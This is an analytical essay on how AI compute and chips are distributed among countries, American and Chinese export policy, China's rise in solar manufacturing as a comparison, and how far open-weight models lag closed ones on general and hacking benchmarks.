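*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18 per cent is spread over all other countries, rich and poor. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power relative to an H100 chip. If the same shares apply, about 3 million of these are outside the United States and China.

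Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. A start-up in Nairobi that rents chips in Europe or South Africa may still be renting from an American company.

The main source on data-centre capacity in Africa is the industry's own body, the Africa Data Centres Association. Its 2026 report counts 360 megawatts in operation, 238 under construction and 656 planned, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), drawing partly on the association's figures, reports that Africa has 0.6 per cent of the world's capacity and 18 per cent of its people, while the United States has close to 45 per cent of capacity. The United States therefore has more than 300 times as much capacity per person as Africa.

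Other counts differ. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* reports that an official of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, put Africa's capacity at about 500 megawatts, or 1 per cent of the world's. By the newspaper's own world total of 122 gigawatts, 500 megawatts is only 0.4 per cent. All of these figures include ordinary data centres that store files and run websites. For AI compute alone, a speaker quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* put Africa's share at about 0.2 per cent. Brazil has a similar share of the world's computing power, though it has 1 per cent of the data centres, according to the moderator of a 2025 panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide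 a Global Alliance for AI* (2025)).

If developers finish every African project, the continent's capacity will more than triple. The association still expects Africa's share to stay about the same, because other regions are building too. Nelson and Phelps's model predicts a similar result for a follower that grows only as fast as the frontier.

The World Economic Forum reports that many African data centre operators have under-used racks and slower returns than they expected, because demand is uncertain and AI chips are expensive. Smaller African buyers face high prices and long waits for chips, while suppliers serve the largest cloud companies first. A government that pays for another data centre building may therefore do little to relieve the chip shortage.

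### Five ways to get computing power

Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting its work by itself gives a government control. The options differ more clearly in who can stop the service and who can see what runs on it.

| Route | Who can stop it | Who can see the work |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | The exporting government can refuse new chips, parts and support, but installed chips keep running | The owner |
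| Renting from a cloud company | The company, or the government that regulates it | The company sees accounts and usage, and can reach data that the customer has not protected |
| Hosting a foreign data centre | The operator and its home government; the host can cut the power | The operator and its customers; the host, only through its own laws |
| Sharing a regional centre | The host state, the operator and the funders | The operator, under rules the members agree |
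| Subsidising a national pool | The government that pays; exporters, when chips need replacing | The companies that run the chips; officials see who applied and why |

Buying chips gives a state the most control over them, but it is the hardest route for a poor state. The exporting government may also want to know where the chips go. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) describes growing interest in Washington in verifying chips' locations after sale, because smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of chips to China. A chip's location reveals much less than its workload, but with tracking, a ministry that bought chips to escape foreign supervision would still be under some.

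Renting chips is clearly better than buying them for occasional training, since adapting the larger Sunflower model took about $260 of chip time. Renting 64 chips all year at $4 an hour each costs about $2.2 million, nearly as much as buying them. Distance from the data centre matters less than critics of renting suggest. TechEconomy reports that a signal from an African user usually takes more than 70 to 100 milliseconds to reach a cloud region abroad, against 35 to 45 where there is a local region such as South Africa's. Users won't notice that difference with a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer, but they may with a live voice service.

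Countries with cheap electricity often hope to sell computing to foreigners. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, models this trade for 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost of producing compute and sell at world prices, so that cost differs by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. More expensive loans, unstable regulation or a buyer's doubts about data protection can cancel out the advantage of cheap electricity. These results come from a calibrated model, but the Gulf states fit them well, since they have cheap capital and political agreements with Washington as well as energy.

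Hosting a data centre also gives a state less control over it than its location suggests. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. Those companies are subject to American law wherever the servers are.

At the Internet Governance Forum panel, Fabro Steibel of Brazil's Institute for Technology and Society proposed a "GAVI for AI", named after the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. One group would raise and account for the money, another would decide what to buy and a third would distribute the purchases. Pooled orders would give small countries more bargaining power but would not create more chips, and OpenAI's representative on the panel pointed out that rich countries are short of them too. Canada's representative announced $10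 million, with British participation, for a shared compute network. That would buy about four clusters of the size Moonshot recommends for K3.

India's government subsidises the hourly price of chips that private companies own and run. By late 2025 its IndiaAI Mission offered more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Start-ups and universities get compute without the state having to build a data centre, and officials can favour work on Indian languages. If the chips average the power of an Nvidia H100, they make up about 0.2 per cent of global AI compute, while India has a sixth of the world's people.

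### American export rules and the Gulf

Because American companies design most AI chips, American export law reaches buyers almost everywhere. The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country was in the middle tier and could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, with more for companies and governments that met American security conditions. This tier included India, Brazil, the Gulf states, Switzerland and Poland. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not restrict open weights.

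The 50,000-chip cap would have affected latecomers very unevenly. At 700 watts each, that many chips draw 35 megawatts, about a tenth of Africa's working data-centre capacity. Malawi would never have come near the limit, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards it. India and the Emirates, with plans for hundreds of thousands of chips, had good reason to object.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed full-stack exports, which bundle chips, models, cloud services and applications. Buyers get a working system sooner this way, but they depend on one country for every layer of it.

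The Gulf states still needed licences, and Washington negotiated with them directly. In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati government announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about 14 times Africa's current working capacity. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The United States relaxed its curbs on the Emirates again in 2026, after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline published alongside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

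The same conflict put the projects at risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Other governments have probably also noticed that money and wartime support mattered a great deal in getting the Emirates their chips. Security conditions mattered too, but they were mostly about keeping the chips away from China. The case offers little encouragement to a state that hopes to earn access by testing its AI systems carefully.

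### What China offers, and whether refusal backfires

China mainly offers poorer countries models, training and a say in international AI cooperation. MITSMR Middle East reports that 29 countries, 10 of them African, signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres, but the reported pledges do not include chips.

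Chinese institutions also argue that American controls damage cooperation on safety. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) say that "technological blockades" make countries less able and less willing to take part in global AI governance. CSIS, a Washington think tank with very different sympathies, also warns that export controls aimed at China could stop developing countries from building their own systems and push them towards Beijing.

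According to the supplier-substitution argument, a latecomer that is refused a technology will buy it elsewhere or learn to make it. Buying elsewhere is plausible for AI models, since developers in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria already use Chinese ones. But those developers chose on price and quality, and American companies were willing to sell to them. Their choices show that a substitute exists, but are much weaker evidence of the effect of being refused.

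Latecomer states have no comparable substitute for American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. China needs nearly all of Huawei's output at home. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. Some of this smuggling seems to pass through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps give Washington a reason to be wary of selling chips even to latecomers with which it has no dispute.

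The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case against the argument that refusing to sell chips to latecomers pushes them away from the United States. When American officials objected to the Chinese links of G42, an Emirati AI company, it said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. The threat of refusal brought a rich latecomer closer to the United States. The threat worked because Nvidia's chips were far ahead of the alternatives and because the Americans then did sell.

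The second half of the argument, that refusal leads to domestic production, rests almost entirely on China. Controls gave Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips, and Huawei's chips could run K3 from the day of its release, according to 张's article. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, adds that K3 could write fast low-level code for chips from both Nvidia and another vendor, which may reduce dependence on Nvidia's software. Yet the same Chinese news outlet, Yicai, had reported a week earlier that Moonshot was pausing new consumer subscriptions for lack of compute. China is still short of chips despite years of effort, a large electronics industry and heavy state support. Kenya or Peru could not expect to do better, and India would need many years.

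No one has seen what a general refusal to supply chips would do either, because the one rule that would have capped sales to most of the world never took effect. The 29 signatures in Shanghai do not settle the question. Russia, Belarus and Cuba were unlikely to buy American chips anyway, and Brazil can join an organisation and still buy from Nvidia. On present evidence, a refused latecomer would probably use Chinese open models on whatever chips it could get, including American ones it rents abroad. That is weaker substitution than CSIS fears, but it would still leave Washington with less say over which models such a country runs.

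### Whether to spend at all

*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026), written for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that most developing countries should not attempt expensive AI industrial policy. Grigorian's reasons are that public debt is already high and that governments often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. He thinks these countries can still afford to adopt AI, by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use. Argentina shows how difficult it is to go further. President Milei wants the country to become a regional AI power, but CSIS notes that cuts to education and science have come with an exodus of its best engineers.

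The counterargument is that countries also lose ground by waiting. At the Internet Governance Forum panel, Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, said the barriers perpetuate themselves because investment goes where compute already is, so places without it fall further behind. Grigorian largely accepts this, adding in the rest of his title that developing countries can't afford to sit the race out either, so the dispute is about what they should buy.

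Governments have little reason to rush to buy chips. World AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so if India added none for three years, its share would fall from 0.2 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. A government that buys a cluster to keep its place in the world will have to spend more every year. Waiting also lets it buy better chips for the same money, which is Abramovitz's point about replacing old machines.

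Skills and data collection are harder to postpone than hardware purchases. A team that never adapts a model will not learn to judge the ones that foreign companies offer, and a country that waits for cheaper hardware before recording a small language may lose its elderly speakers. Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, advises health ministries on this basis. He thinks most developing countries cannot own the hardware but can keep the ability to choose a model, leave it and judge whether it works. Of these, judging needs the least domestic compute and the most trained people. A ministry could begin with one chip, a small open model and a few hundred questions written by its own nurses.

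## How China caught up in solar manufacturing

Chinese companies made 1.6 per cent of the world's solar cells and panels in 2003 and more than a third in 2008. They exported nearly all of them, because hardly anyone in China was installing solar power yet. Most of the technology came from Europe, the United States, Japan and Australia. *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010) examines how the companies acquired it, using interviews with ten of them and an analysis of 79,642 patents.

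Making a solar panel takes four stages. A chemical plant purifies silicon into polysilicon. Furnaces melt the polysilicon into ingots, and saws slice the ingots into thin wafers. A cell factory turns each wafer into a cell, which produces current in sunlight. An assembly plant then solders cells together behind glass to make a panel, which the industry calls a module. Each stage makes a standard product that companies trade, so a newcomer can do one stage and buy its inputs from other companies.

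| Stage | China's share, 2007 | Share of the whole chain's profit, 2007 | Firms selling complete production lines, 2009 | China's share, 2024 or latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2.5% | 41% | No count | About 90% |
| Ingots and wafers | Under 5% | 41% | 1 for ingots, 9 for wafers | 97% of wafers |
| Cells | 27%, with modules | 11% | 15 | 80–95% of capacity |
| Modules | 27%, with cells | 7% | 26 | 86% |

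The figures for 2007 and 2009 are from de la Tour and colleagues. The recent polysilicon figure is from *Recent trends*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The recent wafer figure is from pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025), and the module figure is from *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025), by the IEA's solar programme, PVPS. For cells, the table gives the range that REN21 (2026), a renewable-energy policy network, reports across all the stages.

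### Machines, people, customers and credit

Chinese companies began with cells and modules, where machines were easiest to buy. Equipment makers sold complete, ready-to-run lines and trained the buyer's engineers and technicians, so buyers got much of the know-how along with the machines. The equipment makers also learned from their customers' experience and passed improvements on to later buyers. Chinese companies eventually spent about $30 billion on equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. They hardly ever bought licences, and de la Tour and colleagues knew of only one, from 2008. Patents did not keep Chinese companies out, because too many equipment makers competed for any one of them to control the technology.

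Running the machines well still took experience, and Chinese engineers who had worked abroad brought much of it home. Shi Zhengrong earned a doctorate at the University of New South Wales and worked for an Australian company, Pacific Solar. He returned to China in 2000 and founded Suntech a year later in partnership with the city of Wuxi, according to Climate Scorecard's *The Chinese Government as Solar Power Entrepreneur*. Suntech's first line opened in 2002 and could make 10 megawatts of cells a year. Shi had help from Ted Szpitalak, who had spent years buying and setting up mostly second-hand equipment for the university's laboratories. A week after Suntech, the German company SolarWorld opened a 30-megawatt line, on which it reported spending €40 million, according to *Revisiting the history books*, an account of Suntech's beginnings. Other Chinese companies also recruited people with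 experience abroad. At the country's three largest solar firms, 61 per cent of board members had studied or worked abroad. Skilled staff moved between Chinese companies so often that the nine biggest agreed not to hire one another's staff.

The customers for Chinese panels were also abroad. From 2000, Germany's feed-in tariff required electricity suppliers to buy solar power at a guaranteed price, and other countries adopted similar schemes. The world solar market grew by 45 per cent a year between 2003 and 2009. German buyers needed panels that met a standard more than they needed an inventive supplier, and Suntech obtained certification to reassure them. According to pv magazine's *The butterfly effect of Chinese PV listings* (2019), Suntech's sales to Germany attracted American investment banks, which then looked for other Chinese solar companies to list on the stock market. Germany's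 subsidy therefore helped Chinese competitors of German manufacturers to raise capital.

Chinese public money mattered as well. Nahm (2023) argues that local governments did the most to build the export industry, by investing in factories. Once Beijing had designated solar a strategic emerging industry, local governments could also arrange cheap loans from state-owned banks. Many cities backed companies that made the same product, which led to fierce price competition. This hurt even pioneers such as Suntech, which defaulted on its bonds in 2013.

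Researchers broadly agree on this list of causes. Zhang and Gallagher (2016), in *Innovation and technology transfer through global value chains*, also stress foreign markets and the international movement of talent. It is harder to say how much each cause contributed, because these studies look at the country that succeeded. Anyone with the money could buy a complete cell line, so the availability of the machines alone cannot explain why China bought so many more than Brazil or Turkey. Engineers with foreign experience, and local officials willing to finance them, are more likely explanations.

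### The move into polysilicon

Cells and modules earned only 18 per cent of the solar supply chain's profit in 2007. Polysilicon was much more profitable, but the business was hard to enter. Although the principles of the main production method, the Siemens process, had been public for decades, making polysilicon cheaply required precise control of every reaction, and the established producers kept their methods secret. The United States, Germany and Japan made more than 80 per cent of the world's supply, and few firms sold the equipment.

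The Chinese state therefore funded its own research. By 2006–07 China accounted for 37 per cent of the world's patented inventions in silicon production. That share overstates China's progress, because Chinese solar companies patented minor improvements to impress the officials who gave out subsidies, and they filed only 1 per cent of their patents abroad, against 26 per cent for Japan. Silicon output, which is better evidence, rose from 1,100 tonnes in 2007 to 18,000 in 2008, though de la Tour and colleagues still thought it too early to predict success.

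By 2022 China had more than 80 per cent of every stage of solar manufacturing. It had invested ten times as much as Europe in new capacity since 2011, according to IEA research summarised in PV Tech's *‘Diversification is a must’*. Cheap energy and labour also helped, and explain 65 per cent of the cost gap in wafers and polysilicon, according to the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. Secrecy delayed China by some years but could not stop it, because it had money, cheap power and its own cell factories as customers.

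### The learning curve

Panels became much cheaper as output grew. Economists describe such a fall with a learning curve:

C(Q) = C0 (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Q is the total amount that the industry has ever produced, and C(Q) is the cost per watt at that point. C0 is the cost at an earlier total, Q0, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The share of the cost that a doubling removes is the learning rate:

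learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With a learning rate of 20 per cent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024 and cut the cost of a panel to 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of its original level. The world's solar capacity has doubled roughly ten times since 2003, when it was a little under 3 gigawatts (GW). It was 2,960 GW by the end of 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026).

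The cost of building large solar plants has fallen faster than a 20 per cent learning rate predicts. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports International Renewable Energy Agency figures showing that it fell to 12 per cent of its 2010 level. World solar capacity was about 40 GW in 2010 and has doubled about six times since, so a fall of 20 per cent per doubling would have left the cost at 25 per cent of its 2010 level. The actual fall implies a learning rate of about 29 per cent. These costs include land, wiring and labour, so the rate for panels alone may differ.

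Learning explains only part of the recent fall in panel prices. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024, a drop of more than 60 per cent in two years. Total capacity less than doubled in that time, so a learning curve of 20 per cent per doubling explains less than a third of the drop. The rest came mainly from a glut. Local governments had heavily subsidised the industry with land, tax breaks and loans, and by 2024 the world could make more than twice as many modules as it installed. Even so, Willis (2026), in *ITRPV 2026*, reports that the industry's annual technology roadmap found the long-run curve intact.

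The curve shows that cost fell as output rose. It does not prove that making more panels caused the whole fall, because research also advanced over the same years and cheaper panels attracted more buyers. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, argues that the flood of cheap standard panels from China delayed better designs or even prevented some of them. This is hard to test because nobody can observe designs that never reached the market. According to Chinese state media, Chinese companies now lead in perovskite cells, one of the most promising alternatives, so the standard panel has at least not stopped all progress.

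Q counts everyone's output, so a latecomer company that can buy the latest machines starts near the bottom of the curve without having paid for the earlier doublings of output. Without those machines, it has to work its way down.

### Tariffs, cheap panels and Chinese export controls

The United States put duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012. The European Union followed in 2013 and dropped its measures in 2018. By then, some of the Western firms the duties might have protected had failed, including Germany's Q-Cells, which filed for insolvency in 2012. The duties moved some factories to Southeast Asia, but China still makes about 85 per cent of the world's panels, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Global Supply Chain Report* (2025). *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (pv magazine Australia, 2026) cites IEA research that a single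 wafer plant in Inner Mongolia could supply the solar demand of the European Union and India combined.

Latecomers that make no panels gained by importing them, without first having to learn to make polysilicon. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) estimates that Pakistan had 52 GW of solar power at the end of 2025, more than Australia or Italy. Pakistan's official figure is lower. African countries imported about 15 GW of Chinese panels in the year to June 2025, about 60 per cent more than in the year before.

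China is now moving to guard its own know-how, much as the polysilicon producers once guarded theirs. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 12 solar technologies, according to Reuters' *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026). The draft would ban the export of methods for making some thin wafers, perovskite cells and tandem cells, which stack two materials to capture more light. It would also ban the export of large-scale fluidised-bed technology, a cheaper way to make polysilicon than the Siemens process. Companies would need permission to export the most advanced methods for three other cell designs, including TOPCon, which had 70 per cent of the market in 2024. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers.

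The proposal would not cover finished panels or technology below set thresholds, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beyond Solar Panels* (2026). The fluidised-bed method made only about 15 per cent of polysilicon in 2025 (TaiyangNews, *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*), so most of today's production methods would remain for sale. Pakistan can keep buying panels, though they may cost a little more because China ended its tax rebate on solar exports in April 2026. Countries that want to make their own cells and wafers have the most to lose.

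### India's later start

India first tried to build its solar industry through a local-content rule. Under its National Solar Mission, which began in 2010, many developers who sold solar power to the government had to use Indian-made cells and modules. The United States challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization (case DS456), and India lost in 2016, first before a panel and then on appeal. WTO rules let governments favour local suppliers in their own purchases, but the exception did not apply because the Indian government was buying electricity, not panels. India also argued that solar cells were in short supply, but the appeal judges held that supply includes whatever a country can import.

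India then turned to tariffs, which reached 40 per cent on modules and 25 per cent on cells in 2022. Das reports in *India’s solar PV manufacturing capacity hits 100 GW* that India's module capacity rose from under 3 GW to 100 GW in a decade. Ojha (2026) reports in *India’s solar module overcapacity to persist through 2030 as capacity reaches 233GW* that it had reached 233 GW by September 2026, but the factories were running at only 35 to 40 per cent of capacity.

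Cells are the weak point in India's solar manufacturing. The government estimates that India can make 27 GW of cells a year, but people in the industry put working capacity at 16 to 18 GW. A new rule required many projects to use Indian cells from June 2026, and some module makers had to shut factories while they waited up to eight months for supplies, according to Reuters' *India's solar push idles factories unable to shake reliance on China* (2026). Icon Solar cut its output from 3.2 GW to 1 GW. Panels with Indian cells cost almost twice as much as those with Chinese ones, according to China Money Network's *Solar Manufacturing Crisis Threatens India's 2030 Renewable Energy Goals* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story.

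India's solar industry in 2026 is less developed than China's was in 2007, when China was strong in both cells and modules and weak only in the earlier stages of production. China had also bought its first production lines from competing foreign suppliers and sold the output to subsidised customers abroad. India sells mainly at home, and its most obvious source of modern equipment is China, which has already curbed exports of solar-manufacturing technology to it. The credit-rating firm India Ratings expects the new controls to delay Indian ingot and wafer plants or raise their costs, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (2026). The WTO ruling probably explains little of this, since a local-content rule would not have supplied the missing know-how.

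### How far the comparison with AI goes

Open-weight models help latecomers in some of the ways that complete production lines did. They provide the results of work others paid for, and engineers learn by using them. Buyers of a cell line learned to make cells, but Sunbird can learn very little from Qwen's weights about how Alibaba made Qwen. Sunbird has learned to adapt a model, which is closer to assembling solar modules than to purifying silicon. Engineers can learn more from fully open-source models such as OLMo.

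AI work also divides into stages, and the cheapest are cheaper than in solar. A small module plant cost about $25 million in 2007, while Sunbird's larger model took about $260 of chip time to adapt. But moving up to later stages is much harder in AI. In solar, a cell plant cost about five times as much as a module plant of the same capacity, which a successful company could finance from profits or a bank loan. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, compared with eight chips for a few hours to adapt an existing model. India's idle module factories suggest that even in solar, success at the easy stage does not by itself lead to the next.

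Of the conditions that helped China catch up in solar, foreign demand is the one AI latecomers most clearly lack. Germany paid a high price for solar power regardless of who made the panels, and a panel works as well in Bavaria as in Jiangsu. No foreign government is offering to pay extra for Ugandan AI services, and a Luganda-language model has few customers outside Uganda. A company in India or Brazil might grow by selling at home, but it would compete there with American and Chinese models from the start.

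The comparison with solar fails most clearly in chipmaking. A solar start-up in 2009 could choose among 15 sellers of complete cell production lines. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and American-led restrictions keep those machines out of China. The polysilicon case shows that a determined state can eventually work out a guarded process, but an advanced chip depends on many such processes at once, and China is still short of chips.

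The frontier also moves faster in AI. Solar technology changes too, and the market share of TOPCon cells rose from 30 to 70 per cent in a single year, but a kilowatt-hour from an old panel is worth as much as one from a new panel. An old AI model cannot do some of the work that customers expect from a new one. This limitation matters less for a tax office that wants routine letters than for a company that wants to sell programming tools.

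China could also restrict the supply of AI models, as it has begun to do with solar know-how. The October draft covers 23 AI technologies and could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Technology that is already public through open source is exempt (Global Times, 2026, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*), so the published copies of K3 should not be affected. It is less clear whether Moonshot could publish a successor of that size without a licence.

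Solar panels are also not dangerous. Their spread took business from competitors such as Q-Cells, but almost everyone who bought a panel gained. If an AI model that can help with a cyberattack spreads as quickly, it may harm people who never used it. The equipment makers also asked Chinese companies for little except payment. China did not have to accept any safety rule to get its cell lines, so its rise in solar does not show whether access makes a state more willing to accept one.

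## Does latecomer demand spread dangerous capabilities?

The case that it does has four steps:

1. Latecomer demand gives laboratories more reason to publish weights.
2. Each release puts capable models into more hands.
3. Those models help people do serious harm.
4. Nobody can recall a release.

Latecomer demand adds to the danger only if the first three steps are all true. The last step makes any damage lasting. Researchers have often measured the abilities of open models, but hardly anyone has studied how much latecomers influence the decision to publish them.

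### What latecomers add to the demand

Latecomer demand spreads a dangerous model only if the laboratory would otherwise have kept it closed or published it later. Chinese laboratories publish open models mainly to win customers from better-known American rivals, and Beijing supports them for its own reasons. Neither motive depends much on demand from countries like Uganda or Peru. American businesses also use these models widely, as the House committees found, so they would have a large market even without latecomers.

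Poorer latecomers are a small part of that market. Sunflower's models had a few hundred downloads each, while Qwen's had billions. Richer latecomers, such as Germany and Japan, have many more developers and probably matter more, although no published figures cover them separately.

Poorer latecomers also mostly want small models, while the models that worry security testers are usually very large. This only partly reduces the risk, because a model that fits on a consumer graphics card is a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

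There are also many suppliers. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. A criminal needs only the best of these models. If latecomer demand persuaded one company to publish, the others would still offer something similar.

Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu, gave a different reason for publishing GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed developers should not control them. That argument applies equally to users in leading AI countries and in latecomer states.

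Latecomers may have more influence through politics than through the market. China's draft rules of October 2026 could restrict exports of its largest models, but Chinese officials present open models as help for developing countries. If Beijing cut off the supply, it would lose goodwill among governments whose support it wants. Latecomers' demand might therefore lead Beijing to allow some releases it would otherwise stop. This is a guess, because Beijing has not yet had to choose between restricting exports and keeping that goodwill.

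### How far open models lag

Testers estimate the capability lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, then counting the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to do as well. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Since January 2026, the best open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was about three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up in general ability.

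*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI ran two kinds of test in July 2026. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, of which 18 suit a data analyst with little security training and eight need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

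AISI's other test used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

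The open models were also cheaper. One run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task, compared with $15 for Opus 4.6.

AISI's ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run bank. AISI has only a few ranges and treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

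Other testers get similar results. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking but only the older GPT-5.2 on general ability. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found open models 5.7 months behind on hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that lag for GLM-5.3.

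In July, AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability that spring. Moonshot has since roughly matched them with K3.1 Pro, its newest model, launched in October and released as open weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with the June successor to Mythos Preview on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

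| Tester and date | Ability | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Models from January to September | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 |
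| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 |

A short lag can still leave a wide gap in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives the results of joint tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model has to write a working attack for each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models and 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did.

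Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, which GLM-5.2 had not done. The institutes called these results preliminary. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer of those models would get much less help with an attack.

Nelson and Phelps's model predicts a short lag and a wide gap when the frontier moves fast. Lyptus measures a model by the length of the hacking tasks it can handle, in the time they would take a person. That length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. If D is the doubling time and L is the lag, an open model can handle tasks this long relative to the frontier:

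relative task length = 2^(−L/D)

If open models lag the best closed ones by 5.7 months, they can handle tasks half as long. If the lag is four months, the tasks are about 61 per cent as long, and if it is seven months, about 43 per cent. Spending more on tokens can make up some of the difference. When Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

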